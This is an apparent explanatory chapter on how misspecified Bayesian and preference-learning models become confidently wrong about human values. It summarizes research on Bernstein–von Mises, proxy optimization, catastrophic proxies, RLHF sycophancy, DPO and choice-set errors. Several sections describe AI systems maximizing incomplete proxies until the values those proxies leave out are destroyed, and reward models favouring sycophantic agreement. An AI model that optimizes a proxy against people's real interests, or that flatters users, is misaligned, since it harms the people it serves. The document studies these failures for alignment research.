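A learner that allows any weight on speed between 0 and 1 can represent the evenly balanced driver. With β back at 1, it would estimate her weight on speed at 0.45, give or take 0.05, if she took the back street on 55 of 100 trips. Learners of this kind usually report an interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability. If the model is correct and the sample is large, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. This follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that the posterior approaches a bell curve whose width matches how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another.

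Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews what happens when the model is wrong. Under regularity conditions, the posterior still approaches a bell curve:

posterior ≈ Normal(θ̂, D⁻¹)

Here θ̂ is the value that best fits the sample, and D measures how sharply the fit worsens away from θ̂. D grows in proportion to n, so the curve's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does when the model is right. But θ̂ now varies around the KL-closest value instead of the true one.

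The driver described earlier, with a weight of 0.4 on speed and a β of 3, looks just like one with a weight of 0.2 and a β of 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 will therefore settle on 0.2. After 100 trips, its 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32, which already excludes the true weight. After 10,000 trips, it runs from 0.19 to 0.21. The width correctly indicates how much the estimate would change with a different sample of 10,000 trips and the same assumption about β. It does not reflect the gap between 0.2 and the true weight of 0.4, because that gap does not vary from sample to sample.

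The width can also be wrong as a measure of sampling error. The real variance of the estimate from sample to sample is

D⁻¹ V D⁻¹

where V is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the data) at the closest value. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because V sits between two copies of D⁻¹. If the model is correct, V equals D and the formula reduces to D⁻¹. If the model is wrong, V and D can differ, but the posterior's variance is still D⁻¹.

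Suppose a driver chooses a road each Monday and keeps to it until Friday, and that she picks the back street in 60% of weeks. A learner that treats every trip as a separate decision will estimate the share correctly on average. After 100 trips, it will report a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, but the real figure is 11 points because she has made only 20 decisions. V is five times D here, and in large samples a 95% interval would contain the correct share only about 62% of the time. If she instead strictly alternated between the roads, the share would hardly vary and the learner's interval would be too wide.

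The posterior can narrow even faster when the closest hypothesis lies at the edge of the range the learner allows. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) finds that the posterior shrinks at a different rate when the prior's range excludes the true value. Suppose a designer assumes that every driver puts a weight of at least 0.5 on speed, and treats all such weights as equally likely. The driver's true weight is 0.2, and β is 1, as the learner assumes. As the number of trips n grows, the posterior concentrates just above 0.5, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. After 100 typical trips, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.53. A learner that allowed all weights would report an interval about eight times as wide, which would contain the true weight.

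### Strong support for the wrong model in practice

Real hypotheses are seldom exactly equally wrong, so with enough data the learner should settle on the one closest to the truth. Yang and Zhu show that, for a long time before then, the learner can often be certain of a worse one. In their coin example, they moved one hypothesis from 40% to 42% heads, slightly closer to the truth than the other, which stayed at 60%. With 1,000 tosses, the learner still gave the worse hypothesis more than 99% of the probability in 14.8% of samples. This happened in more than 1% of samples at every size from 36 tosses to 11,611. The problem arises only when the hypotheses are wrong in opposite directions. If they are 40% and 42%, the learner settles on the better one without such reversals.

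Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for inferring evolutionary trees from DNA often produce near-certain results. The first such analysis gave a tree of great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. Later studies sometimes found near-certain support for conflicting trees, depending on which species the researchers included or which model of evolution they assumed, so at least some of that certainty must have been misplaced.

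To see how this could happen, they simulated DNA from four species on a known tree in which two of the species shared a very short period of common ancestry. Different sites in the DNA evolved at different rates. The analysis assumed a single rate, so all three candidate trees came with a wrong model of evolution, although the true tree was the least wrong. They ran 1,000 simulations at each length of DNA:

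| DNA sites | True tree gets less than 1% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% of datasets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

In the simulation, increasing the data from 1,000 sites to 10,000 made an analysis about four times as likely to become almost certain of a wrong tree. The problem disappeared only at a million sites. The simulation used trees that were deliberately hard to distinguish, so the percentages don't estimate how often published trees are wrong.

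Yang and Zhu argue that an inference method should not be so sensitive to its assumptions, and that biologists have spent three decades building more elaborate models of evolution without reaching a correct one. They accept that blaming the user may be legitimate, since Bayes' rule correctly summarizes the evidence for the hypotheses it is given and the user left out the true one. Their objection to this sensitivity applies at least as strongly to human values, because nobody has a complete list of what people care about.

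In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) looked for the same problem in two published analyses. The first compared nine versions of a model of the economy that central banks use as a starting point, and gave one of them a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues created 1,000 datasets by resampling blocks of the original data (bootstrapping) and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of the datasets, a single version received more than 99%, but that version varied among five of the nine. The economists who did the original analysis had continued with a version that their own calculation gave a probability of only 1%.

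The second analysis used brain scans to determine where speech signals enter a network of three brain regions, and it gave one region a probability of 100%. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 people in the study, most of the resamples supported the same region, but a noticeable share conclusively supported a different one. The resampling shows that the published conclusions of both analyses depended heavily on which data the researchers had, which a probability of 99% or 100% does not convey. It cannot show that the conclusions were false, because nobody knows the right answer in either case.

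To find out when this is likely, Oelrich and colleagues worked out how much the log-odds between two linear regression models vary from sample to sample. They identified three causes of large swings, two of which have simple counterparts in the route example:

- The models' best approximations to the truth are far apart. If the route learner's two hypotheses were 55% and 45% instead of 80% and 20%, then 55 trips in 100 would produce odds of only 7 to 1.
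- The models underestimate the noise in the data. In the route example, this means assuming too high a β. Tripling β cubes the odds between weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so a thousand to one becomes a billion to one.
- The models are flexible in ways they do not share, so each can fit accidents of the sample that the other cannot.

Because of the first cause, a short list of very different user types is the arrangement most likely to produce false certainty when a real user falls between the types. This is awkward for designers, since such a list looks like a sensible way to cover the possibilities. Oelrich and colleagues recommend filling the gaps with a continuous range of models where possible. This would help the evenly balanced driver, but not one whose values involve something that no model in the range includes.

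### When more data favour worse hypotheses

In the examples so far, the learner ends up with the closest hypothesis if one is closer than the rest. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) describe an experiment in which the learner moved away from the closest hypothesis as data arrived. Their learner predicts a number from up to 50 inputs, much as a system might predict a driver's rating of a route from 50 of its features. Its hypotheses are linear formulas that use different numbers of inputs, and all of them assume that the random error is equally large everywhere.

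The data broke that assumption because about half of the observations contained no noise. For each observation, the researchers simulated a coin toss. On one outcome, the inputs and the number to predict were all zero. On the other, the number to predict was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise with a variance of 1/20. In the route example, this would be like having half of the ratings come from one familiar street that the driver always rates the same.

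Of all the learner's hypotheses, the formula with the correct four inputs had the smallest KL divergence from the truth and the smallest squared errors, and it implied the right average size for those errors. Yet over 30 runs, the learner shifted its weight to formulas with many useless inputs as the sample grew. Its predictions were poor, and its actual squared errors were larger than it predicted. In a control experiment with equal noise everywhere, the same learner with the same prior did very well on all these measures.

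With 50 inputs, the learner recovered only at very large sample sizes, and with 100 it took much longer. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs it would never recover, though they stress that they have not proved this.

This happens because a Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over its hypotheses. Formulas with many inputs agree where all the inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere. Their average is therefore precise at the zero points, which are noiseless, and vague at the others. This matches the real pattern of noise better than any single formula can. The useless inputs gain weight because they help the average imitate the uneven noise, even though each formula describes the data poorly. In one run, after about 90 observations, the average had outperformed the best single formula by a margin with a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's own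 assumptions.

This result is consistent with the theorem about the closest hypothesis, which holds only under certain conditions. Grünwald and van Ommen show that their setting violates a related set of conditions that is among the weakest known. But the result means that a designer cannot assume a misspecified learner will find the closest hypothesis in a reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen's proposed remedy, giving the data less weight in Bayes' rule, restored good predictions in these experiments.

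It is less clear how common such failures are. Grünwald and van Ommen call their own data "evilly chosen", and the effect is weaker when the easy points contain a little noise. The longer first version of the paper, *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), reports that the standard method worked quite well with one alternative prior until the researchers increased the share of easy points. Bochkina attributes the failure largely to the prior, and calculates that weaker prior settings would move the posterior closer to the right answer. However, in her calculation half of the points have twice as much noise as the rest, whereas in the experiment half had no noise. The prior alone also doesn't explain why the learner did well in the control experiment.

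### Is the closest hypothesis good enough?

When no available hypothesis is true, becoming certain of the closest one is the best possible outcome in some problems. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner that wrongly assumes bell-shaped errors can still find the correct average relationship between inputs and outcomes. For linear models, Grünwald and van Ommen show that the KL-closest hypothesis also makes the smallest squared errors and correctly estimates their average size. For someone who wants those things from a linear model, that hypothesis is as good a target as any other, provided that the learner converges to it.

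But KL divergence measures how well a hypothesis predicts the observed choices, whereas a value learner has to make good decisions for someone. The hypothesis that predicts best can lead to worse decisions than another would, even on the choices from which the system learned. If the driver who uses the back street on 60% of trips is noisily rational with the β of 1.16 that the learner assumes, her weight on speed is about 0.41, but the learner allows only 0.2 and 0.8.

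This time the learner watches her choose between a bypass, which scores 5 for speed and 1 for quiet, and a country lane, which scores 0 for speed and 2.5 for quiet. She values the bypass about 1.2 more than the lane and takes it on 80% of trips.

| Weight on speed | Predicted share of trips on the bypass | KL divergence from her choices | Road it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (true) | 80% | 0 | Bypass |
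| 0.2 | 44% | 0.26 | Lane |
| 0.8 | 99% | 0.38 | Bypass |

The closest hypothesis, a weight of 0.2, recommends the wrong road. It is closest because KL divergence heavily penalizes a hypothesis that gives a low probability to something that happens fairly often. A driver with a weight of 0.8 would almost never take the lane, so each trip down the lane multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by about 41, while each trip on the bypass divides them by only 2.2. After about 120 trips, the expected log-odds correspond to odds of a million to one in favour of 0.2, and the learner sends the real driver down the lane, which she avoids four times out of five.

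The closest hypothesis is sometimes a good guide. In the original choice between the main road and the back street, 0.2 gives the right recommendation for this driver and 0.8 gives the wrong one. Whether the closest hypothesis helps depends on the decisions the system will face, which KL divergence does not take into account.

In this example, becoming certain also made the learner's advice worse. Before it had seen any of her trips, it gave both hypotheses equal probability, so it would have acted on their average, a weight of 0.5, which is closer to her true weight than either hypothesis. It would have recommended the bypass, which is better advice than it gave after seeing 120 trips.

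## When the hypothesis space leaves out what people value

The learner that sent the driver down the country lane took into account that she cared about speed and quiet, but its hypothesis space included too few ways of weighing the two. A hypothesis space can fail more seriously by omitting something the person cares about, or by assuming that her values take a form they do not have, such as a single score for each option.

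### A consideration the data never reveal

Suppose that another driver likes speed but dislikes noise twice as much:

r(road) = speed − 2 × noise

The learner records only speed and estimates the weight she puts on it. Its data cover only her choices between ordinary city roads, where each extra point of speed comes with an extra point of noise. A road that is one point faster is therefore worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her, and with β = 1 she takes it on about 27% of trips. Because the learner's model leaves out noise, it can match this rate only by giving speed a weight of −1, as if she disliked speed.

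The estimate is also precise. When the speed gap is 1 and the driver takes the faster road with probability p, each choice adds p × (1 − p) units of information about the weight. Here that is about 0.197, so after 400 choices the standard deviation of the estimate is 1/√(400 × 0.197), or about 0.11. The true weight is +1, about 18 standard deviations from the estimate.

In this example, the winning hypothesis, "dislikes speed", correctly predicts every observed frequency, and it will also pass a test on half of the trips if the learner sets them aside. On these roads it makes the same predictions as the true description, "likes speed but hates noise", which the learner cannot express. A check of absolute fit therefore won't reveal the error. It would have done so in the earlier example, where the learner had to decide whether an evenly balanced driver loved speed or loved quiet, because both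 hypotheses predicted her choices badly.

The error appears on the first road that is both fast and quiet. Suppose a main road is one point faster than the alternative, and the city lays quiet asphalt so that it is no longer noisier. The driver will take it on 73% of trips, but the learner predicts 27% and recommends the slower road. If the asphalt makes the main road a point quieter than the alternative, she will take it on 95% of trips, and the learner will still predict 27%.

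A learner that also recorded noise would do better with the same 400 choices, even though they determine only the sum of her weights on speed and noise, about −1, but not each weight separately. If it started with a bell-shaped prior for each weight, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, it would estimate her weight on speed at −0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The true weight of +1 is only about one standard deviation from that estimate. The learner that left noise out gave a precise but wrong estimate because it had assumed in advance that her weight on noise was zero.

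Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and its size depends on how strongly the missing quality correlates with the recorded one. If the faster road had been a point noisier on half of the trips and a point quieter on the other half, the learner would have estimated a weight of about +0.45. That estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true size.

### What happens when a system optimizes an incomplete model

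A system that acts on its model can also change the conditions under which the model worked. It looks for options that score well on the qualities in its model, and nothing in the model leads it to protect the others.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this in a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources mean she can't have as much of everything as she would like. She gives a robot a proxy, a reward function that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot maximises the proxy.

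Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four values, and because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the values' squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement.

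Suppose that none of the four attributes can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the other two, for a true utility of 16. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, true utility can rise to 20, the highest possible total, when all four attributes equal 5. The designers would be pleased with these early results. But the proxy is only 10 at that point and can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. True utility is then 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

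Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization of the proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall and on how the person values trade-offs. Their main theorem assumes that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) This holds, for example, when utility and resource use are each a sum over attributes, further gains in an attribute bring less and less utility per unit of resources, and the resources needed per unit of gain never approach zero. Under this assumption, optimizing an incomplete proxy will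 eventually reduce the person's utility to any given level, however low, if one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, some incomplete proxy can reach its maximum without reducing utility that far.

The theorem describes the eventual outcome, so early gains may still be real. It also does not guarantee disaster if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. The model makes the favorable assumption that its robot has the right sign on every attribute it includes, whereas the learner that missed noise wrongly inferred that the driver disliked speed.

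Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does, but this means protecting many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person could replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the robot may destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, since the safest response is then to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes no resources, however, the person can choose a proxy containing the attributes she currently cares about most, and small steps will make her better off as long as she changes the proxy before the robot has moved too far. Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state in their model, but she must know at each step which attributes matter most and least to her.

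### Proxies that are nearly right

A designer might include every attribute in a proxy and still get it wrong by simplifying how the attributes combine. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Sven Neth's objection that the earlier result covers too few kinds of proxy.

Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that increase with every attribute the person cares about but may trade them off differently. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it with ever more power drives expected human value down to its level in the worst state of the world, and partly catastrophic if this drives it below some chosen level. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which raising any attribute requires lowering another. When the attributes have limits, a partly catastrophic proxy that increases with every attribute exists exactly when this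 frontier contains a state whose human value is below the chosen level.

Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and values both meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do. One point on the frontier is to serve as many meals as possible regardless of satisfaction. Some proxy that values both attributes will rate that point highest. Similarly, a routing system that accounts for a driver's preference for speed and quiet could send her down the noisiest road in town if no other road is as fast. It would not choose a road that is both slower and noisier than another. A proxy of this kind can be fully catastrophic only if the set of possible states has an unusual shape.

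They then ask whether testing the system's values against human values would help. Suppose there are finitely many states, human values run from 0 to 1, and no state scores a perfect 1. If the test allows an error on even one state, a catastrophic proxy can pass. For example, a system might set two railway switches, which have four possible combinations. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is right about three-quarters of the states, and a system using it will choose the crash. If people consider some states perfect, and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other state.

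In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can always pass even a very strict test. Cross and colleagues let the developers choose how much the proxy may disagree with the true values and how often it may exceed that limit, as long as neither is zero. They then construct a proxy that passes by adding a spike to the true values that rises to the maximum at the worst possible state. If the spike is thin enough, random testing will almost never land on it, but a powerful optimizer will search for exactly such a point. A test that gave the worst state itself some probability could rule out total catastrophe, but not outcomes arbitrarily close to it.

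These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show training is likely to produce one, and describe their own spiked proxy as unnatural. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable each proxy is. A preference for simple proxies would not settle this, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe them. The results also concern unlimited optimization, whereas an app that picks from ten existing roads has far fewer chances to find a spike.

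The theorems do show that a model's good average agreement with human values is weak evidence about the option an optimizer will choose. A narrow posterior has the same weakness. Cross and colleagues suggest designs that optimize less, such as a quantilizer, which picks from a top share of its options instead of always taking the best.

### One score for people who disagree

So far, we have treated each person's values as a reward function, even if the learner could not represent it. But many systems fit one reward function to the choices of many people, who may not share a single set of values.

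Suppose a navigation app has to choose a default setting. Setting A saves a little time, and 60% of drivers gain 1 from it and nothing from B. Setting B avoids rough roads, and the other 40%, who have back pain, gain 10 from it and nothing from A. If drivers always pick the setting that benefits them, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then estimates A's lead as log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. After 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.065, so the learner is almost certain that A is better.

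The average driver, however, gains 0.6 from A and 4 from B, so B is ahead by 3.4. The learner got this wrong because a reliable choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. The learner again predicts the pooled choices perfectly.

People who prefer majority rule might say that A is the right default, and nothing in the data contradicts them. But it is a mistake to treat the fitted score as an estimate of average utility. The score is in effect a vote count, although the learner's designers may have thought it measured how much people benefit.

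How reliably people choose also affects whether the vote agrees with average utility. If everyone is noisily rational with β = 1, drivers who gain 1 from A pick it only 73% of the time, while those who gain 10 from B almost always pick B. A then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the learner correctly ranks B higher, but by only 0.25 instead of 3.4. In this example, A wins the vote once β exceeds about 1.6, so more reliable choices can make the learner's ranking worse.

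The information the learner lacks, here whether a driver has back pain, is sometimes called hidden context. It can also vary for one person. A driver might want quiet roads only when her baby is asleep, for example. If the app records the context, it can offer each group its own setting. But choosing a single default would still require a way to compare the groups' gains, and drivers who always chose the option they preferred would make the same choices whether the second group gained 10 or 1,000.

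### Preferences that go round in circles

With more than two options, pooled choices may not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of drivers rank three roads in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of drivers prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Any score that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, which most drivers would reject.

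One person can have circular preferences as well. Suppose a driver compares roads on speed, quiet and cost, and takes whichever is better on two of the three. If road A ranks first for speed, second for cost and third for quiet, while road B ranks first for quiet, second for speed and third for cost, she prefers A to B. If road C ranks first for cost, second for quiet and third for speed, she prefers B to C and C to A. Her choices are completely predictable, but if each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the three roads equal scores and predicts that she chooses at random.

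Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, construct an example in which such a misfit reverses a conclusion. They ask when human comparisons will lead a reward model to favour answers that endorse a user's false beliefs. In the example, responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The language model produces the four with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, which determine how often each pair appears in the comparisons.

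People prefer c to b, b to d, and d to c, so their preferences form a circle. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores are −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d, which imply predictions far from the truth:

| Comparison | How often people prefer the first response | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| c against b | 64% | 53% |
| b against d | 98% | 58% |
| d against c | 94% | 40% |

To see whether people favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues average the true log-odds of people preferring the agreeing response over the correcting one across all such comparisons. The average is 0.32 in favour of agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses would differ by exactly that amount. Instead, the fitted scores favour the correcting responses by about 0.07.

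This happens because the fitted scores follow each response's overall win rate. Against an opponent drawn at random from the language model's responses, c wins about 54% of the time, b 51%, and a and d 43% each, and the scores rank them in the same order. The near-certain win of b over d strongly affects the average log-odds, but d is rarely the opponent, so that win adds little to b's overall win rate.

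The reversal favours honest answers here only by accident. More data would not change it, because the calculation already assumes that the learner knows every preference probability exactly. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the reward model will favour agreement if people's bias towards it is large enough compared with the model's average error. That guarantee does not apply in this example, because the average error on the relevant comparisons is about 17 percentage points and some probabilities are extreme, so the bias would have to exceed about 8.8. The example proves that a reversal is possible, but it does not show that reversals are common. Unlike the missing noise, this misfit can be detected in the data by comparing the model's predictions with people's choices.

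### Values with no common measure

Some philosophers argue that even one thoughtful person's values may not fit on a single scale. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, applies this view to AI. The paper draws on Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it ranks any two outcomes as equally good or one as better than the other. If Berlin is right, there are some pairs in which neither outcome is better and the two are not equally good.

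Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. A driver can go home by a fast road or by a slower one that passes her elderly father's house, and she can't say which is better. If they were exactly equal, making the fast road a minute faster would make her prefer it, but she still can't decide. No pair of numbers can represent this, because equal numbers would mean that saving a minute decides it, and unequal numbers would mean that she had a preference to begin with.

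A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all utility functions assigns zero probability to the possibility that no utility function represents a person's values. This is true even if it spreads its probability widely across the functions. Spizzirri makes this objection to assistance games, in which a system treats a person's utility function as unknown and estimates it through interaction. On this view, assuming that a utility function exists is itself a claim about values, which the designers have presented as a technical choice.

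One response is to replace the single score with several separate objectives and rule out only the options that are worse than another option on all of them. Spizzirri calls this a real improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act. A content moderation system that has narrowed its options to those that best balance free expression and safety must still pick one. It can weigh the objectives against each other after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, but asking becomes impractical when there are many decisions.

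This argument is less damaging than it looks, because people with incommensurable values also have to act. If neither road home is better, the driver does nothing wrong by picking one, and neither does a system that picks one for her. If the system keeps the objectives separate, it can at least identify such choices and ask her about the important ones.

Another reply is that a utility function may be a good enough approximation. The driver probably takes each road about half the time, so a learner would give them equal scores. If it values the saved minute at 0.1, it will predict that she now takes the fast road on 52.5% of trips instead of 50%. Detecting the difference would take roughly 1,500 trips. For everyday recommendations, the approximation does her almost no harm. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor, which would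 include a route planner.

The approximation is riskier when a system applies it to choices unlike those it has seen. If a learner has assigned a fixed exchange rate between minutes saved and a woman's visits to her father, it will rank a large enough time saving above ever seeing him again. Data from more trips will increase its confidence in that rate, but can't show that she would accept such a trade. The argument that there is no correct utility function depends on Berlin's view, which philosophers dispute, but even if that view is wrong, a useful approximation can fail when the system relies on it too far from the data.

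### Why direct preference optimization limits the rewards it can express

Designers can also narrow the hypothesis space unintentionally through the way they train a system. They usually train a reward model on human comparisons, then use it to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this restricts the reward functions the method can consider.

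The two-stage procedure rewards good responses and penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Let π₀(a) be the original probability of response a, π(a) the new one, and λ the strength of the penalty. If the model could produce any set of probabilities at all, the best choice would be

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/λ)

which rearranges to

r(a) = λ × log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. DPO puts the rest of the formula into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the language model until it predicts the human choices. Each setting of the language model therefore corresponds to a reward function, and DPO can learn only these reward functions.

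Real language models cannot produce every set of probabilities, because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response. The rewards they can express form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all reward functions, and the true reward usually lies outside it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then picks the reward function on the surface whose predicted choices have the smallest KL divergence from people's actual choices, as other misspecified learners do. DPO weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which responses people compared.

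Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The language model starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable number, θ, which makes the probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. If it raises the first response relative to the third, it must lower the second. Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third. People prefer the first, and DPO raises it until the gap between those two scores is correct, at the expense of the best response. With λ = 10, the results are as follows:

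| Response | True reward | Score inferred by DPO | Original probability | After DPO | After two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 37% | 32% |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 33% | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Average reward | | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

DPO learned the reverse of people's preference between the first two responses and made the language model slightly worse than before training, even though the data were unlimited and followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If most comparisons had been between those two responses, DPO would have moved the model in the right direction.

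The two-stage procedure uses the same limited language model but does better because its reward model can represent all three rewards. It then searches for the best behaviour the language model can produce, which cannot be worse than the original. This advantage depends on learning the rewards accurately. A reward model that misses a consideration or pools the preferences of people who disagree would introduce its own errors.

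Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified method, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the score of each response in the data. These numbers let the method represent rewards that the language model cannot express. To keep them from accounting for all the data by themselves, the method allows only adjustments that would not change the result of two-stage training. In the example, it must adjust the first two scores by the same amount but can adjust the third freely. Adding 1.5 to the first two lets DPO's part of those scores be −0.5 and 0.5, so the totals are 1, 2 and 0. These match the true rewards apart from a constant, and the language model now moves towards the best response.

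They tested AuxDPO on two benchmarks with three language models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they trained the models either on part of it or on a separate collection of preferences. AuxDPO improved accuracy more than DPO did in all 12 comparisons, though another existing method, IPO, beat AuxDPO in one. On a test of academic subjects, the largest model initially answered 25.4% of questions correctly. After training on the separate preference collection, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

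The theory behind AuxDPO assumes that a penalty is strong enough to keep the language model close to its original behaviour, and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward function. The experiments show that the method can help in practice, but they do not show that it works by correcting the misspecification, because the extra numbers might improve training in other ways. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a model favours correct or better answers, which is easier to check than whether it has learned what people value.

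## When the model of how people choose is wrong

Even if the hypothesis space contains the driver's true values, a learner can misinterpret her choices if its behavioural model is wrong about how reliably she picks the road she prefers, which roads she knows about or how far ahead she plans.

### How much one choice proves

Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities, that road A is better for a driver by 1 or that road B is better by 1, and thinks them equally likely. The learner then sees the driver take road A. Under the noisily rational rule, a driver for whom A is better by 1 takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). Because the two possibilities are symmetric, this is also the learner's new confidence that A is better, which is 73% if it assumes β = 1 and 99.3% if it assumes β = 5.

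If the driver's real β is 1, she takes the worse road 27% of the time. The learner that assumes β = 5 will therefore be wrong in 27% of such cases, although it calculates an error rate of about 1 in 150.

More trips reduce the error in this example. After three trips, the learner assigns at least 99.3% probability to the road she took more often being the better one, but it is the worse one 18% of the time. After 11 trips, it is the worse one 5% of the time. The learner therefore tends towards the right answer but is overconfident along the way. Assuming too low a β makes the learner underconfident instead. If it assumes β = 1 for a driver whose real β is 5, it assigns 73% probability after one trip to the road she chose being better, when that is true 99.3% of the time.

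The error does more harm when reliability varies. Suppose the driver chooses carefully on weekdays (β = 5) and carelessly at weekends (β = 1). She takes A on one weekday and B on two weekend days. The log-odds in favour of A should be 5 − 2 = 3, which gives A a probability of 95%. A learner that assumes β = 5 throughout calculates 5 − 10 = −5 and assigns B a probability of 99.3%. Some learners estimate β from the data along with the values, but with a single β for the whole week, two careless trips would still outweigh a careful one.

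### Options the person never had

The learner may also be wrong about a person's choice set, meaning the options open to her. The driver who loves quiet takes the main road because she has never heard of the back street. If the learner considers weights on speed of 0.2 and 0.8 and assumes that β = 1 and that she knows both roads, each trip down the main road multiplies the odds in favour of "loves speed" by about 3.3. Even odds become about 163,000 to one after ten trips. If the learner's model included only the main road, her choice would have a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and the odds would not change.

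*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye. A robot that wrongly assumes she also considered the cheaper, fuller packet will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The paper studies cases where the robot thought the person's choice was possible, because a choice it had thought impossible would immediately reveal that its assumptions were wrong.

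They simulated people demonstrating paths across four grids that contained lava. Each person picked the best path from a random choice set, and the robot interpreted that path as if it had been chosen from a different random set. The robot's prior included the true values. The researchers compared the robot's certainty with that of a robot that knew the correct set. They also measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set. Negative regret means the mistake helped. In the table, "best path" means the best one in either set, and each row summarizes 24 trials.

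| Paths the robot thinks the person could have shown | Could the person show the best path? | Robot's typical confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| All her real options and others | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and others | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| All her real options and others | No | Too low | 0.23 |
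| Some of her real options and others | No | Mixed | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the mistake often left the robot's own path unchanged. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad outcomes. The worst had a regret of 24.7, when reaching the goal was worth only 2. In one example of how this happens, the person has two bad paths and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contains that path and several better ones, but none that is worse, so it concludes that she wants long walks and as much lava as possible, when she wants the opposite.

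The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove a general version of this symmetry. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets, swapping her set with the robot's turns every loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

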